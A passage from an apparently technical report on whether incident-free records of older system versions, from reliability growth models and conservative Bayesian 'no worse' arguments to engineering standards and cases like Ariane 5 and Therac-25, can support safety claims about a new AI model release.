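Later models relax some of these assumptions. Goel and Okumoto let each repair succeed only with some probability, which slows the improvement, but the failure rate still never rises. In another of their models, the expected number of failures by time t is a(1 − exp(−bt)), where a is the expected total number of bugs and b is the rate at which testing finds them. The failure rate then declines smoothly towards zero.

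In the Jelinski–Moranda model, the rate falls only when a failure leads to a repair. A record without incidents contains no such repairs, so the rate stays at φN and the calculation reduces to complete pooling. A developer that claims a falling hazard therefore has to point to improvements made for other reasons, such as fixes for faults found in tests, and show that those faults could have caused the serious incidents in question. *A Bayes method for assessing product-reliability during development testing* (Mazzuchi and Soyer, 1993) allows for a related limit on improvement by dividing failures into those that engineers can fix and those they can't.

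Littlewood and Verrall (1973), in *A Bayesian Reliability Growth Model for Computer Software*, instead assumed that repairs make a lower failure rate likely but not certain. As Soyer explains, the rate at stage i comes from a gamma distribution whose mean falls as i increases. They justified this downward trend by the programmer's intention to improve the software. The programmer may not succeed, and Littlewood and Verrall (1974), in *A Bayesian Reliability Model with a Stochastically Monotone Failure Rate*, proposed a model that can represent decay as well as improvement. Soyer also describes later models in which repairs can introduce new bugs.

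A clean record does little to distinguish improvement from decay. Suppose each generation's hazard comes from a gamma distribution with a = 1. If b rises from 100 for generation 1 to 400 for generation 4, the mean hazard falls from 0.01 to 0.0025, and the chance of the clean record in the four-generation example is 3.8%. If b instead falls from 400 to 100, the mean hazard rises from 0.0025 to 0.01, and the chance is 6.3%. The record is slightly more likely under decay, but only because the oldest models had the most use.

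Military engineers use a reliability growth model that resembles the capability trend. In this *power law model*, the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly with the logarithm of total testing time, and the line can slope down or up. A US National Academies panel that reviewed the Department of Defense's use of such models considered them reasonable for planning tests, and suggested basing the slope on systems with a similar structure. The panel did not support using the models to predict future reliability without thorough validation, and it expected validation to show that their predictions regularly fail beyond the very near future.

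The panel also explained why reliability can fall during development. When engineers add functions in stages, a more advanced version may be less reliable because the new part causes more failures than the latest repairs prevent. A change of conditions can have the same effect. If engineers fix the faults they find at low temperatures and then test at high temperatures, they may see more failures even though the system has fewer faults. A new AI model may likewise have fewer of its predecessor's faults but fail more often because customers give it harder tasks.

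Zhao and colleagues object to relying on such trends even when reliability has been improving, because a downward trend in failures doesn't mean that every update is an improvement. The prediction for the latest version matters most for safety, but a growth model can't show that an update has raised the failure rate until the next failure occurs. To extrapolate safely, a company would need sound evidence that every update reduces hazardous failures, and the paper suggests that making this case may be infeasible.

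Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) also conclude, in a report for Britain's defence laboratory, that each software version needs some road testing of its own. In California, the lowest rate of human takeovers of self-driving cars that any manufacturer achieved fell from 195 per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019, although the figures don't record the types of road, and drivers may simply have come to trust the cars more. For machine-learning components, Bloomfield and colleagues consider data from earlier versions probably unusable, because engineers can't explain how the components work well enough to show that the old data still apply.

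Growth models can still help an assessor choose a prior. Zhao and colleagues consider this appropriate if the model's past predictions have proved reliable at the confidence level the assessor needs. If the assessor wants 99% confidence, about 99% of the predictions the model previously made at that level should have been correct. Researchers have rarely checked growth models at such high confidence levels.

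### Assuming a direction without a slope

An assessor may be confident about the direction of change but not its size. Smith (1977), in *A Bayesian Note on Reliability Growth During a Development Testing Program*, considered a system that goes through several stages of pass-or-fail testing. The method assumes that the chance of success rises at every stage, gives each stage's chance a uniform prior subject to that order, and estimates the reliability of the final version.

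To apply the same idea to the four-generation example, suppose the assessor uses a flat prior over hazards with λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₃ ≥ λ₄, so that no generation is more hazardous than the one before. Each older model's hazard is then generation 4's hazard plus some non-negative amount, so all 1,000 clean units limit generation 4's hazard. Its 95% bound is 0.0030, the same as under complete pooling.

Reversing the order, so that λ₁ ≤ λ₂ ≤ λ₃ ≤ λ₄, raises the bound on generation 4's hazard to 0.037, about twelve times its previous value. Generation 4's hazard is now generation 1's hazard plus three increases. All 1,000 units of exposure limit generation 1's hazard, but only 600 limit the increase from generation 1 to 2, 300 the increase from 2 to 3, and 100 the increase from 3 to 4.

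That is higher than the 0.030 from generation 4's own exposure, because the prior requires generation 4 to be the most hazardous of the four, which makes a high hazard more plausible from the start. The older models' clean records do lower the bound, which would be 0.078 without them. But no amount of older incident-free exposure could bring it below 0.030, because that exposure doesn't limit how much the hazard can increase from generation 3 to generation 4.

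Engineers already use the reversed order in accelerated tests, such as those that chip makers run at high temperatures. *A general Bayes exponential inference model for accelerated life testing* (Van Dorp and Mazzuchi, 2002) assumes only that failure rates rise with the severity of the conditions, without specifying by how much. *Robust Bayesian approach for reliability prognosis of nondestructive one-shot devices* (2024) also assumes that parts fail sooner under more stress.

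Van Dorp and Mazzuchi still need a prior to determine how much the results at one severity reveal about another. If an assessor expects 90% of parts to survive a fixed period in mild conditions and 80% in harsher ones, their formula gives a correlation of 0.67 between the two survival chances. If the assessor expects only 50% to survive the harsher conditions, the correlation falls to 0.33. Results from one set of conditions are therefore weaker evidence about the other when the assessor expects a larger difference in survival between them.

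These engineers use harsh tests to learn about milder everyday use. If failure rates rise with temperature, parts that survive at a high temperature should do at least as well at a lower one. An AI developer that relies on older models reasons in the opposite direction, from weaker models to a stronger one. It could get the engineers' advantage by testing its newest model on harder tasks and with fewer safeguards than customers will have. If those conditions are at least as hazardous as ordinary use, a clean record in the tests also puts an upper bound on the hazard in ordinary use.

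## Arguing that the new version is no worse than the old

An assessor who can't say how fast hazard changes with capability may still have good reason to believe that a particular new version is no worse than the one it replaces. Engineers in several industries make this argument, and some laws accept it. A group at City, University of London has worked out how much of an old system's record an assessor can apply to a new one under this argument.

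The group uses conservative Bayesian inference, the method behind the staged releases that Bishop and colleagues proposed. The assessor states a few beliefs that the evidence supports and reports the worst conclusion that any prior consistent with them would give. The most important belief here is the *confidence in improvement*, c, which is the probability that the new version, B, fails no more often than the old version, A. If c is 0.9, there is a 10% chance that B is worse, with no limit on how much worse.

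### Two doubts about an untested system

Littlewood and colleagues consider an owner who replaces a safety system A, such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, with a new version B that does the same job. From long experience, the assessor believes, with a remaining doubt of α, that A's probability of failure on demand is at most p. The assessor's confidence in improvement is c, and the assessor has no other information about B.

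If both beliefs are true, B's failure probability is at most p. The belief about A is false with probability α, and B is worse than A with probability 1 − c. In the worst case these two errors never occur together, so the probability that both beliefs are true is only c − α. In all other cases B might fail on every demand. The worst-case expected failure probability of B is therefore

(c − α) × p + [1 − (c − α)] × 1 = 1 − (c − α)(1 − p).

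Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that A fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that B is no worse. Then c − α is 0.89 and the result is 0.11, about a hundred times the figure for A. Almost all of it comes from the 11% chance that B fails on every demand. Even if the assessor knew A's failure probability exactly, the result would still be 0.10.

A few clean tests of B greatly reduce its worst-case expected failure probability, because a system that fails every time can't pass any. The next table gives this probability after various numbers of clean tests, with the same belief about A.

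| Confidence in improvement | Untested | 10 tests | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.0051 | 0.00104 | 0.0010 |
| 99% | 0.021 | 0.0017 | 0.00101 | 0.0010 |
| 100% | 0.011 | 0.0014 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

After 1,000 clean tests, it makes little difference whether c is 90% or 100%. But the result never falls below 0.001, however many tests B passes. The assessor has said that A's failure probability is at most 0.001 and that B's is at most A's, and no finite number of clean tests can rule out the worst case, in which both are exactly 0.001.

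To get below this floor, the assessor has to say more about how good A might be. If there is a 95% chance that A is perfect and a 90% chance that B is no worse, there is at least an 85% chance that both are perfect. The worst-case result after 10,000 clean tests is then about 6 in a million, and it keeps falling as B passes more tests.

An AI developer that measures exposure in system-years would need to add a belief about how bad B could be, because a hazard per system-year has no maximum, while a failure probability can't exceed 1. It is also difficult to put a number on c. Littlewood and colleagues think this may be feasible in some real cases, but they knew of none in which anyone had done it.

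### Why the old system's distribution is an optimistic prior

An assessor who is certain that B is no worse than A might use the probability distribution for A's failure probability as the prior for B. Before B is tested, this is cautious, because it gives B no credit for being better. But Littlewood and colleagues show that it becomes optimistic once B starts to pass tests.

Suppose, for example, that A is equally likely to be perfect or to fail on 1 in 100 demands, and that B then passes 1,000 tests. If B has the same distribution as A, the assessor concludes that B is almost certainly perfect, because a system that fails on 1 in 100 demands would almost never pass that many tests. B's expected failure probability is then 0.0000004.

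But B may be better than a bad A without being perfect. Suppose that whenever A is bad, B fails on about 1 in 780 demands. B would then have a 28% chance of passing 1,000 tests, so the assessor can't rule out this case even if B passes them all. B's expected failure probability is now 0.00028, over 600 times as high as before, because improving B in the cases where A is bad has made its failures harder for the tests to detect.

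The effect is smaller for smoother distributions. In one of the paper's examples, A's failure probability has a beta distribution with a mean of about 1 in 1,000. After B passes 100,000 tests, the worst-case expected failure probability is 26 in a million. Using A's distribution as the prior would give 9 in a million.

Complete pooling with a flat prior does the same thing, because it uses the posterior from the older models' exposure as the prior for the newest. In the four-generation example, suppose the three older models share one hazard and the assessor is certain that generation 4's is no higher. The worst-case 95% limit is then 0.0031, compared with 0.0030 under complete pooling. The gap is small because generation 4 has only 100 units of its own exposure. If it had 9,000 incident-free units, the limits would be 0.00054 and 0.00030. The classical pooled bound still has its 5% error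 rate if the hazard hasn't risen, but the assessor can't always restate it as a 95% probability.

### Grounds for claiming an improvement

*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) describes six kinds of evidence for the value of c, and each has a rough counterpart in AI.

| Evidence that B is no worse | Possible AI counterpart | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|
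| Better development methods | A new model from an improved training process | B may be an unusually poor product of a good process |
| Repairs to known faults | Retraining to remove a failure found in tests | A repair can introduce a new fault |
| An added safety monitor | A filter that can only block actions | The monitor may itself cause failures |
| Earlier tests with more of the demands that strain the hardware | Earlier tests under heavier computing load | The test software may be faulty |
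| Earlier tests with more of the demands that tend to expose design faults | Earlier tests with more of the riskiest tasks | Past experience may be a poor guide to which tasks are risky |
| A proven product moved to an easier setting | An existing model given to users with simpler tasks | The new setting may be hard in unexpected ways |

In the last three rows, the system stays the same but its use changes. The mathematics is identical, with A and B standing for the old and new conditions. Littlewood and colleagues mention the inertial platform that the Ariane 5 rocket inherited from Ariane 4, where the belief that the new conditions were no worse was wrong.

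The stress-test argument divides tasks into types. Let q_i be the chance that a task of type i causes a failure, and t_i the fraction of tasks of that type. The overall failure probability is the sum of t_i × q_i over all types. Suppose an AI agent fails on 1 in 1,000 tasks that involve deleting files and 1 in 100,000 other tasks. If customers ask for deletions in 1% of tasks, the agent's failure probability in ordinary use is about 0.00002. If half the test tasks involve deletions, its failure probability in the tests is about 0.0005. The tester doesn't need to know these values, only that riskier types make up a larger share of the tests than of ordinary use, and that the tasks within each type are similar in both.

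The different kinds of evidence can support different mathematical claims, and some claims lead to much more confidence in B than others do. Salako and colleagues warn assessors that choosing a claim because it gives the best result is unethical and dangerous.

### When more success of A lowers confidence in B

Salako and colleagues asked how much a long clean record for A reduces the testing that B needs. In their main example, a self-driving car must cause no more than 1 fatal event per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States. The engineers aimed for 1 per 10 billion miles, and the assessor is 90% confident that they achieved it. A single vehicle with no predecessor must drive 75.5 million clean miles before the assessor can be 95% confident that it meets the required rate. The rule of three, which uses no prior belief about the vehicle, would require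 300 million.

Now suppose the vehicle, B, replaces an older version, A. The assessor is 90% confident that each version meets the engineers' target, and 95% confident that B is no worse than A. The assessor assumes that no vehicle can have a fatal event rate below 1 in 10¹⁵ miles. The paper's formula for these beliefs gives the following results.

| Clean miles driven by A | Worst-case confidence in B with no miles of its own | Clean miles B needs for 95% confidence |
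|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 75.5 million |
| 1 | 89.5% | 81 million |
| 100 million | 92.5% | 44 million |
| 460 million | 94.1% | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 86% | 112 million |
| 50 billion | 10% | 516 million |

A's record helps considerably at first. The benefit peaks at 460 million miles, where A's record cuts the distance B must drive by more than three quarters. Beyond that point, more incident-free miles from A lower the assessor's confidence in B and eventually almost destroy it. Under other versions of the improvement claim, the benefit peaks at 475 or 529 million miles.

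The explanation lies in the worst-case prior, which puts all of its probability on four combinations.

| Fatal events per mile, A | Fatal events per mile, B | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 85% |
| Just over 1 in 100 million | Just over 1 in 100 million | 5% |
| 1 in every mile | 1 in 10 billion | 5% |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | Just over 1 in 100 million | 5% |

This prior satisfies every belief the assessor stated. For example, B is no worse than A in the first three rows, which add up to 95%. The first clean mile rules out the third row, in which A is terrible and B is good, so confidence in B dips slightly. The next few hundred million clean miles make it unlikely that both versions are inadequate, as in the second row, so confidence in B rises.

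After that, the comparison is between the first and last rows. A vehicle with a rate of 1 in 10 billion is likely to have a fatal event in 50 billion miles, whereas one with a rate of 1 in 10¹⁵ is almost certain not to. An extremely long clean record therefore favours the last row, in which an excellent A is followed by a B that just misses the requirement. The assessor's 95% was an average over all possible values for A, so the remaining 5% could be concentrated where A is best.

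Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to this prior, because experience rarely suggests that an excellent system will have an inadequate successor. They answer that the prior is consistent with all the stated beliefs. An assessor who finds it absurd should look for evidence the analysis left out, or for a mistake in how it expressed the evidence mathematically.

A weak improvement claim may also contribute nothing. If c is 80% in this example, below the 90% confidence that each version meets its target, the amount of testing B needs doesn't depend on c.

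### Unconditional improvement

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, fixed the problem by strengthening the claim. Under *unconditional improvement*, B is no worse than A with probability c whatever A's true failure probability is, even if A is excellent. The last row of the worst-case prior can therefore no longer hold all the probability of an excellent A, because a share c of it must go to a B that is no worse.

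With this claim, worst-case confidence in B rises steadily as A's clean record grows. It approaches a limit that depends on c, the engineers' target ε, the required failure probability p, and B's own record of n clean demands:

c(1 − ε)^n / [c(1 − ε)^n + (1 − c)(1 − p)^n].

As A's record grows, the assessor becomes convinced that A is as good as the prior allows. If A is that good, B is no worse with probability c. In the worst case, all the remaining probability goes to a B that just fails the requirement. B's own clean record then shifts the odds between these two possibilities.

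When B has no record, n is zero and the expression reduces to c, so even unlimited clean use of A leaves the assessor only as confident in B as in the claim that B is no worse than A. If that claim has a probability of 80%, a billion clean years of A can't raise worst-case confidence in an untested B above 80%. The paper notes that A's record could in theory replace testing of B altogether, but only if c is at least as high as the confidence the regulator requires.

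For generation 4 in the running example, suppose the required hazard is 0.01 and the engineers aimed for 0.001. If we treat each unit of exposure as many separate demands and assume unlimited incident-free use of the older models, we get the following limits.

| Confidence in improvement | Confidence in generation 4 at release | After 100 clean units | Clean units needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
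| 60% | 60% | 79% | 282 |
| 80% | 80% | 91% | 173 |
| 90% | 90% | 96% | 83 |
| 95% | 95% | 98% | 0 |

Without data from the older models, the rule of three would require 300 units. With 60% confidence that the new model is an improvement, even an infinite record from the older models reduces that requirement by only 18 units.

Whether an assessor can claim unconditional improvement depends on the evidence. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues contrast two cases. In the first, B comes from an improved development process, whose products have usually been better than those of the old one. This evidence compares two populations of products, so if A was exceptionally good for the old process, an ordinary product of the new one could easily be worse. In the second case, B is A with a specific weakness removed, and an analysis of both designs shows that B must be safer. The analysis might contain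 a mistake, but the chance of that needn't depend on how good A is.

### Later work by the group

*Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) combines the improvement claim with a prior probability that the design has no faults. It finds that experience from before a change can contribute substantially to trust in the changed system, especially while the new version has little experience of its own. This contribution is limited, and its size depends on the strength of the analysis of the change. Aghazadeh Chakherlou's doctoral thesis, *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment* (2024), studies unconditional improvement at length and points out that existing standards let companies use evidence from before a change without specifying how much weight to give it.

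Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, returned to the simpler case of one system without a predecessor. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into any number of ranges and gives each range a probability. Earlier papers had solved such problems one at a time, but this one gives a general solution for the worst-case chance that the next m demands will all succeed, whether or not the system has already failed.

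The paper's comparison with a uniform prior shows how much an unexamined assumption can reduce the testing required. Under that prior, software needs 4,602 clean demands to have a 99% chance of succeeding on the next 46. If the assessor accepts only the probabilities that the prior gives to three broad ranges, the requirement rises to 46,861. The two figures converge as the ranges are divided more finely. With one failure, the requirements are 9,229 and 52,320 demands. The paper doesn't add to the argument for using A's record, but its method could help an assessor to state beliefs about A, or to judge B when A's record is irrelevant.

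Salako and Muhammad also stress that their results are conservative only relative to the assessor's beliefs, the statistical model and the claim being assessed. The worst case for one claim may not be the worst case for another. In their 2026 paper, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, they answer Popov, who had found that conservative Bayesian inference gave more optimistic results than a model that distinguished a vehicle's operating modes. They reply that conservatism is guaranteed only when both analyses use the same evidence and statistical model.

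The 2026 paper gives another reason for caution about very long clean records. If the assessor has some doubt that demands are independent, worst-case confidence first rises as the clean record grows, then falls towards zero. This is because even an unreliable system can succeed many times in a row during a long run of easy conditions.

### A new safeguard on the same model

Suppose the developer keeps generation 4 as it is and adds a filter that can stop an action but can't start one. Let U_A be the set of tasks on which the model would cause an incident without the filter, and U_B the set on which it would still do so with the filter. Every task in U_B is also in U_A, so

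p_B = Σ P(D) over tasks D in U_B ≤ Σ P(D) over tasks D in U_A = p_A.

Salako and colleagues use this argument for a safety monitor added to an existing system, and say that it usually deserves very high confidence. The argument holds for any value of p_A, and the assessor doesn't need to know which tasks are in either set.

The remaining doubt is that a filter might itself cause harm, for example by interrupting an AI agent after it has deleted an old database but before it has written the new one. The argument also assumes that customers keep giving the model the same tasks. If they respond to the filter by granting wider permissions, the probabilities P(D) change and the inequality no longer follows.

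If these doubts are small, the developer can still use most of the evidence from the old record. Under the flat prior, generation 4's 100 clean units support 97% confidence that its hazard is at most 0.035. If the assessor is 98% sure that the filter doesn't increase the hazard, subtracting the 3% and 2% doubts leaves at least 95% confidence that the filtered model's hazard is at most 0.035. Adding the filter therefore raises the 95% limit from 0.030 to 0.035, whereas resetting the count would discard all 100 units.

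### A new and more capable model

When generation 4 replaces generation 3, it may fail in ways that the older model didn't. A more capable model may avoid many of its predecessor's mistakes but still cause an incident on a task that the predecessor couldn't have carried far enough to do damage. Customers will also give it different tasks. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that changing a vehicle to improve its performance doesn't necessarily make it safer.

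Adding a safeguard at the same time doesn't restore the argument. The safeguard may make generation 4 safer than it would otherwise be, but the clean record belongs to generation 3, and generation 4 without the safeguard has no operating record.

Whether the new model is no worse also depends on why the old one had a clean record. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three arguments a developer can make for an AI system's safety: that it lacks the ability to cause the harm (inability), that it has the ability but safeguards prevent the harm (control), or that it has the ability but can be trusted not to use it harmfully (trustworthiness). If generation 3 was clean because it was incapable of causing the incident, its hazard was zero, so generation 4 is no worse only if its hazard is also exactly zero. That is hard to defend if the developer has made generation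 4 more capable, and easier if generation 4 is a smaller, weaker model.

Unconditional improvement therefore fails where AI developers would most like to use it, when the old model has a good record. The better that record, the more likely it is that the old model was too weak to cause the incident, and the less likely that a stronger successor is equally harmless. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the three older models were incapable of causing the incident, and that otherwise they all had a hazard of 0.005. The assessor thinks generation 4 has a 20% chance of being no worse in the first case and a 95% chance in the second, so c, the overall probability that it is no worse, is 72.5%. The 900 clean units then raise the probability that the older models were incapable from 30% to 97%, and c falls to 22%.

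A prior in which an excellent old version A is followed by an inadequate new version B looks absurd for a reactor's shutdown software, but it reasonably describes what might happen with AI models near a capability threshold.

A developer could also try to estimate c from its release history, by counting how often a new model proved no worse than its predecessor. If no model has had a serious incident, the developer would need to compare them on minor incidents or tests, and assume that serious incidents follow the same pattern. Four generations provide only three comparisons. The arithmetic is the same as for perfect and imperfect products. With a uniform prior, c is 80% if the new model was no worse in all three comparisons, and reaching 95% would take 18 such results in a row. Some AI releases have tested worse than their predecessors, and a single such result among the three would lower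 c to 60%.

Tests that compare the two models directly could justify a higher value. The developer could run both on the same tasks, with the same tools and permissions, and look for failures that only the new model produces. But this evidence is about the new model, and the developer has to collect it again for each release. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues more generally that safety evidence must be collected again because model updates can invalidate it. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) recommends recording what changed before reusing earlier evidence about a language model's reliability, and re-estimating that reliability after each change.

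If we are 60% to 80% confident that generation 4 is an improvement, it would still need between 173 and 282 incident-free units of its own to meet the requirement of 0.01 at 95% confidence, even with unlimited incident-free use of its predecessors. Those figures also assume that the improvement is unconditional, which is probably not true of a more capable model.

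## How engineers carry operating records across versions

Engineers had to decide how much to rely on an older version's record long before anyone released an AI model. Rules for industrial controls, railways and medical devices all let a company use experience with an older system, but each set of rules requires a different kind of similarity between the old system and the new one.

### The same component in the same conditions

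IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic and software safety systems, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. If a plant's operators want to use a familiar instrument that nobody has assessed under the standard, the instrument must count as "proven in use", according to the 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023).

ProcessOnline's *Legacy systems and today's safety standards* lists what the plant has to document: the manufacturer's quality management, the component's exact identity, its performance in similar operating profiles and physical environments, and the volume of operating experience. Omron, which makes industrial controls, says a claim based on this record also needs analysis and testing if the earlier conditions differ in any way from the new ones. A good record doesn't excuse the plant from the standard's other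 requirements, such as calculating how often the hardware will fail at random.

A component's failure-free hours all carry over when the component and its conditions stay the same, but they no longer carry over after a software update or a change in use. *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, a 2013 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, describes a draft that would have explicitly required the future use to have the same relevant statistical properties as the recorded past use, and the record to be accurate.

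Engineers can sometimes carry an operating record over to a new version by proving that the change doesn't affect behavior. Suppose a factory replaces a chip, and the manufacturer shows by formal verification that the new chip carries out every old instruction exactly as the old one did. The factory can then keep relying on the operating record of the software that runs on the chip. An AI developer can't show this for a newly trained model, because the model is meant to respond differently from its predecessor.

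The standard grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a function that runs continuously, SIL 1 allows up to 10 dangerous failures per million hours, and each higher level is ten times stricter. The IEC (2016), which publishes the standard, limits its specification for proven-in-use claims about existing software to SIL 1 and SIL 2.

In the same email discussion, Loebl (2013) recalled evaluating a company's proposal to use its software in new American nuclear reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. By the rule of three, fifty failure-free years on one installation (about 438,000 hours) gives a 95% upper bound of 6.8 failures per million hours, which is good enough for SIL 1 but not for SIL 2. SIL 4 would take 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years on one installation.

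If the units in the four-generation example are system-years, generation 4's own record gives a bound of 3.4 incidents per million hours, which is within the limit for SIL 1. Pooling all four generations gives 0.34, which is within the limit for SIL 2. Under the proven-in-use rule, the developer could not claim SIL 2, because the first three generations are different systems.

### At least as safe overall

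Railways replace signals, trains and control software piece by piece, so they need a safety rule that allows for differences between old and new systems. French law requires a new or substantially changed rail system to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to the existing system or to comparable ones. Zhao and colleagues describe this rule and the American one for medical devices as long-established versions of the argument that a new system is no worse than an old one.

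The old system's safety level carries over as a target, and the railway has to show by analysis and testing that the new system meets it. A European regulation from 2013 sets out when a railway can use an existing system as a reference. The reference must have an acceptable safety record and still qualify for approval today. Its functions, interfaces and operating conditions must also be similar to the new system's. A railway can't use this method if no such system exists, as with a driverless line in a country that has never had one.

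"Globally" refers to total risk. A new signalling system may cause more of one kind of accident if it prevents enough of another. An AI developer that adopted this rule could release a model that leaks more passwords than its predecessor if a drop in file deletions made up for it. Someone who wants to limit the rate of password leaks would need to compare that rate separately.

### Equivalent to a device already on sale

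Section 510(k) of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets a company sell many medical devices without the full approval process if the FDA finds each one "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called the *predicate*. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology is different, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the company must supply data showing that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

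The company can rely on the FDA's acceptance of an older device, called the predicate. It doesn't have to count how many patients have used that device without harm, and the FDA may clear the new one without a clinical trial. The company can't rely on the predicate if the new device has a new intended use or uses technology that raises different safety questions.

A weakness of this rule is that the new device can serve as a predicate for the next one. In a 2013 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the predicates of a metal-on-metal artificial hip back through more than 90 devices and five decades. The hip's maker had recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. Each step may have looked small, but together the steps led to a very different product.

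The same drift could occur in a series of AI models if each one has to be only about as safe as the last. If every release is 10% more hazardous than its predecessor, a difference too small for most tests to detect, the tenth successor is 2.6 times as hazardous as the original. Confidence also falls with each release. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that each of ten releases is no worse than the one before. If the doubts are independent, the assessor can be only 60% sure that none of the ten is worse, and in the worst case only 50% sure. A developer can limit the drift by also comparing each new model with a fixed reference.

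### Ariane 5

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight, destroying four scientific satellites. That July, an inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to software inherited from Ariane 4, which had made about 60 flights since 1988 without this failure.

The software calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a format with a limited range. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number grew too large and the conversion failed. The navigation computer shut down. Its backup ran the same software and had already failed in the same way. The calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The board presumed that engineers had kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

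Pooling across the two rockets wrongly assumed that they would use the software in the same way. This failure was almost impossible on Ariane 4's trajectory and almost certain on Ariane 5's. Even if the earlier record had applied in full, 60 clean flights would have shown with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 5% per flight. After the accident, engineers ran the software on the ground with the flight's actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. They would have learned more from one test in the new conditions than from all of the earlier flights.

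### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, killing at least three. Only 11 were in use, all in the United States and Canada. One in Texas had treated more than 500 patients before its first known overdose.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, reused software from earlier models, including routines from the Therac-20. The Therac-20 had independent hardware interlocks that stopped the beam if the settings were unsafe, but the Therac-25 relied on software for much of this protection. A 1983 safety analysis omitted software errors on the grounds that testing and field use had reduced them.

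After the accidents, a physicist at the University of Chicago found that the Therac-20 had one of the same faults. When students entered treatments in unusual ways, the machine blew fuses instead of harming anyone. Its clean record reflected the software and interlocks together, but the manufacturer had treated it as evidence about the software alone. Logging the blown fuses as near misses could have revealed the fault.

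An AI developer would make the same mistake if it gave a new model more freedom because earlier models had caused no incidents while a person approved each of their actions. To find out what those models would have done alone, the developer would have to count how often the person rejected an action.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airlines have flown the Boeing 737 since 1968, and Boeing had built more than 10,000 of them by 2018. The 737 MAX, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved as an amendment to the original 737 certificate, entered service in May 2017. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157. Regulators then grounded the fleet of 387 aircraft, less than two years after the MAX entered service.

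The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward, which changed how it handled at steep angles. Boeing added a function called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically so the MAX would handle like earlier 737s. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. In both accidents that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

Older 737s didn't have MCAS, so their record contained no evidence about it. Boeing assumed that the new aircraft would behave like the older ones, and that pilots would respond to an MCAS fault as they would to a familiar problem with the tail. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the sensor failure, which set off several other alerts at the same time.

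Pooling would also have hidden the problem after the first crash, at Lion Air. One more accident hardly changes the accident rate for a family with five decades of flights, but it was alarming for a model with 17 months in service. FAA analysts who then looked at the MAX alone estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA nevertheless let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

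### How often changes make a system worse

These three cases are famous because they ended in disaster. Reused software that works doesn't lead to public inquiries, so the cases show how a record can mislead, but we can't use them to estimate how often that happens.

The FDA reviewed 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software, according to its 2002 guidance on software validation. In 192 of those (79%), the manufacturer had introduced the defect by changing the software after it first went on sale. This supports treating each update as a possible source of new faults. But the guidance doesn't count the changes that caused no recall, so the risk per change can't be calculated from it.

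Yin and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, sampled repairs to large operating systems and found that at least 15% to 24% of them were wrong and affected users. These figures use the right denominator, the number of repairs, but a faulty repair doesn't necessarily make the whole system less reliable, since some only failed to remove the original bug. Neither study gives the probability that a new release is worse overall, which an assessor needs to quantify confidence that it is better.

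### Waymo's combined miles

Self-driving cars are the closest current parallel to AI models, because they depend on machine learning and their developers update them often. Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 95%. Over the full distance, that amounts to about 3 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. For crashes with any reported injury, the reduction is 82%.

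Most of Waymo's safety research pools the miles from all its software and hardware releases. The company justifies this partly by noting that recent miles make up a larger share of the total because its service has grown. It also says that splitting the miles by release would reduce statistical power, and that studies of technologies such as automatic emergency braking commonly group different versions and even different manufacturers.

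This justification suits Waymo's question of whether its service as a whole has reduced crashes. Waymo treats the safety of a new release as a separate question. It evaluates each new configuration against its own acceptance criteria before release, then uses the road record to check whether that process works. In effect, Waymo treats its releases as a family with a common development process. It has an advantage over AI developers because it releases software often and can observe many members of the family.

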